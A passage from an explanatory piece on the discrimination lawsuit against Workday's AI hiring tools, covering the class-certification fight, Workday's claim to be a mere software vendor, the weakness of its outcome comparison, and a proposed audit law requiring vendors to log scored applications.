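These rulings let the claims proceed but don't establish that anyone suffered discrimination. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, describes the case as a test of whether AI hiring companies can be held responsible for discrimination. The court must next decide whether applicants can sue together. The plaintiffs want nationwide classes, and more than 15,000 people have already joined the age claim, which the court provisionally allowed as a group action in May 2025. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the group action on age. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

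Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters make the decisions job by job. The vendors in the worked case could all make the same argument, and add that the base model isn't theirs.

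One of Workday's weaker arguments is that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little, because unsuccessful applications nearly always end in one or the other. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each kind of employer, but the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The plaintiffs' expert also gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

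Workday's strongest point is that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. If Lin agrees and breaks up the group, each person would have to sue alone, and few would do that over a job they didn't get. An audit law could prevent this problem by requiring vendors to log every application their software scores, with the model version and the employer's settings at the time.
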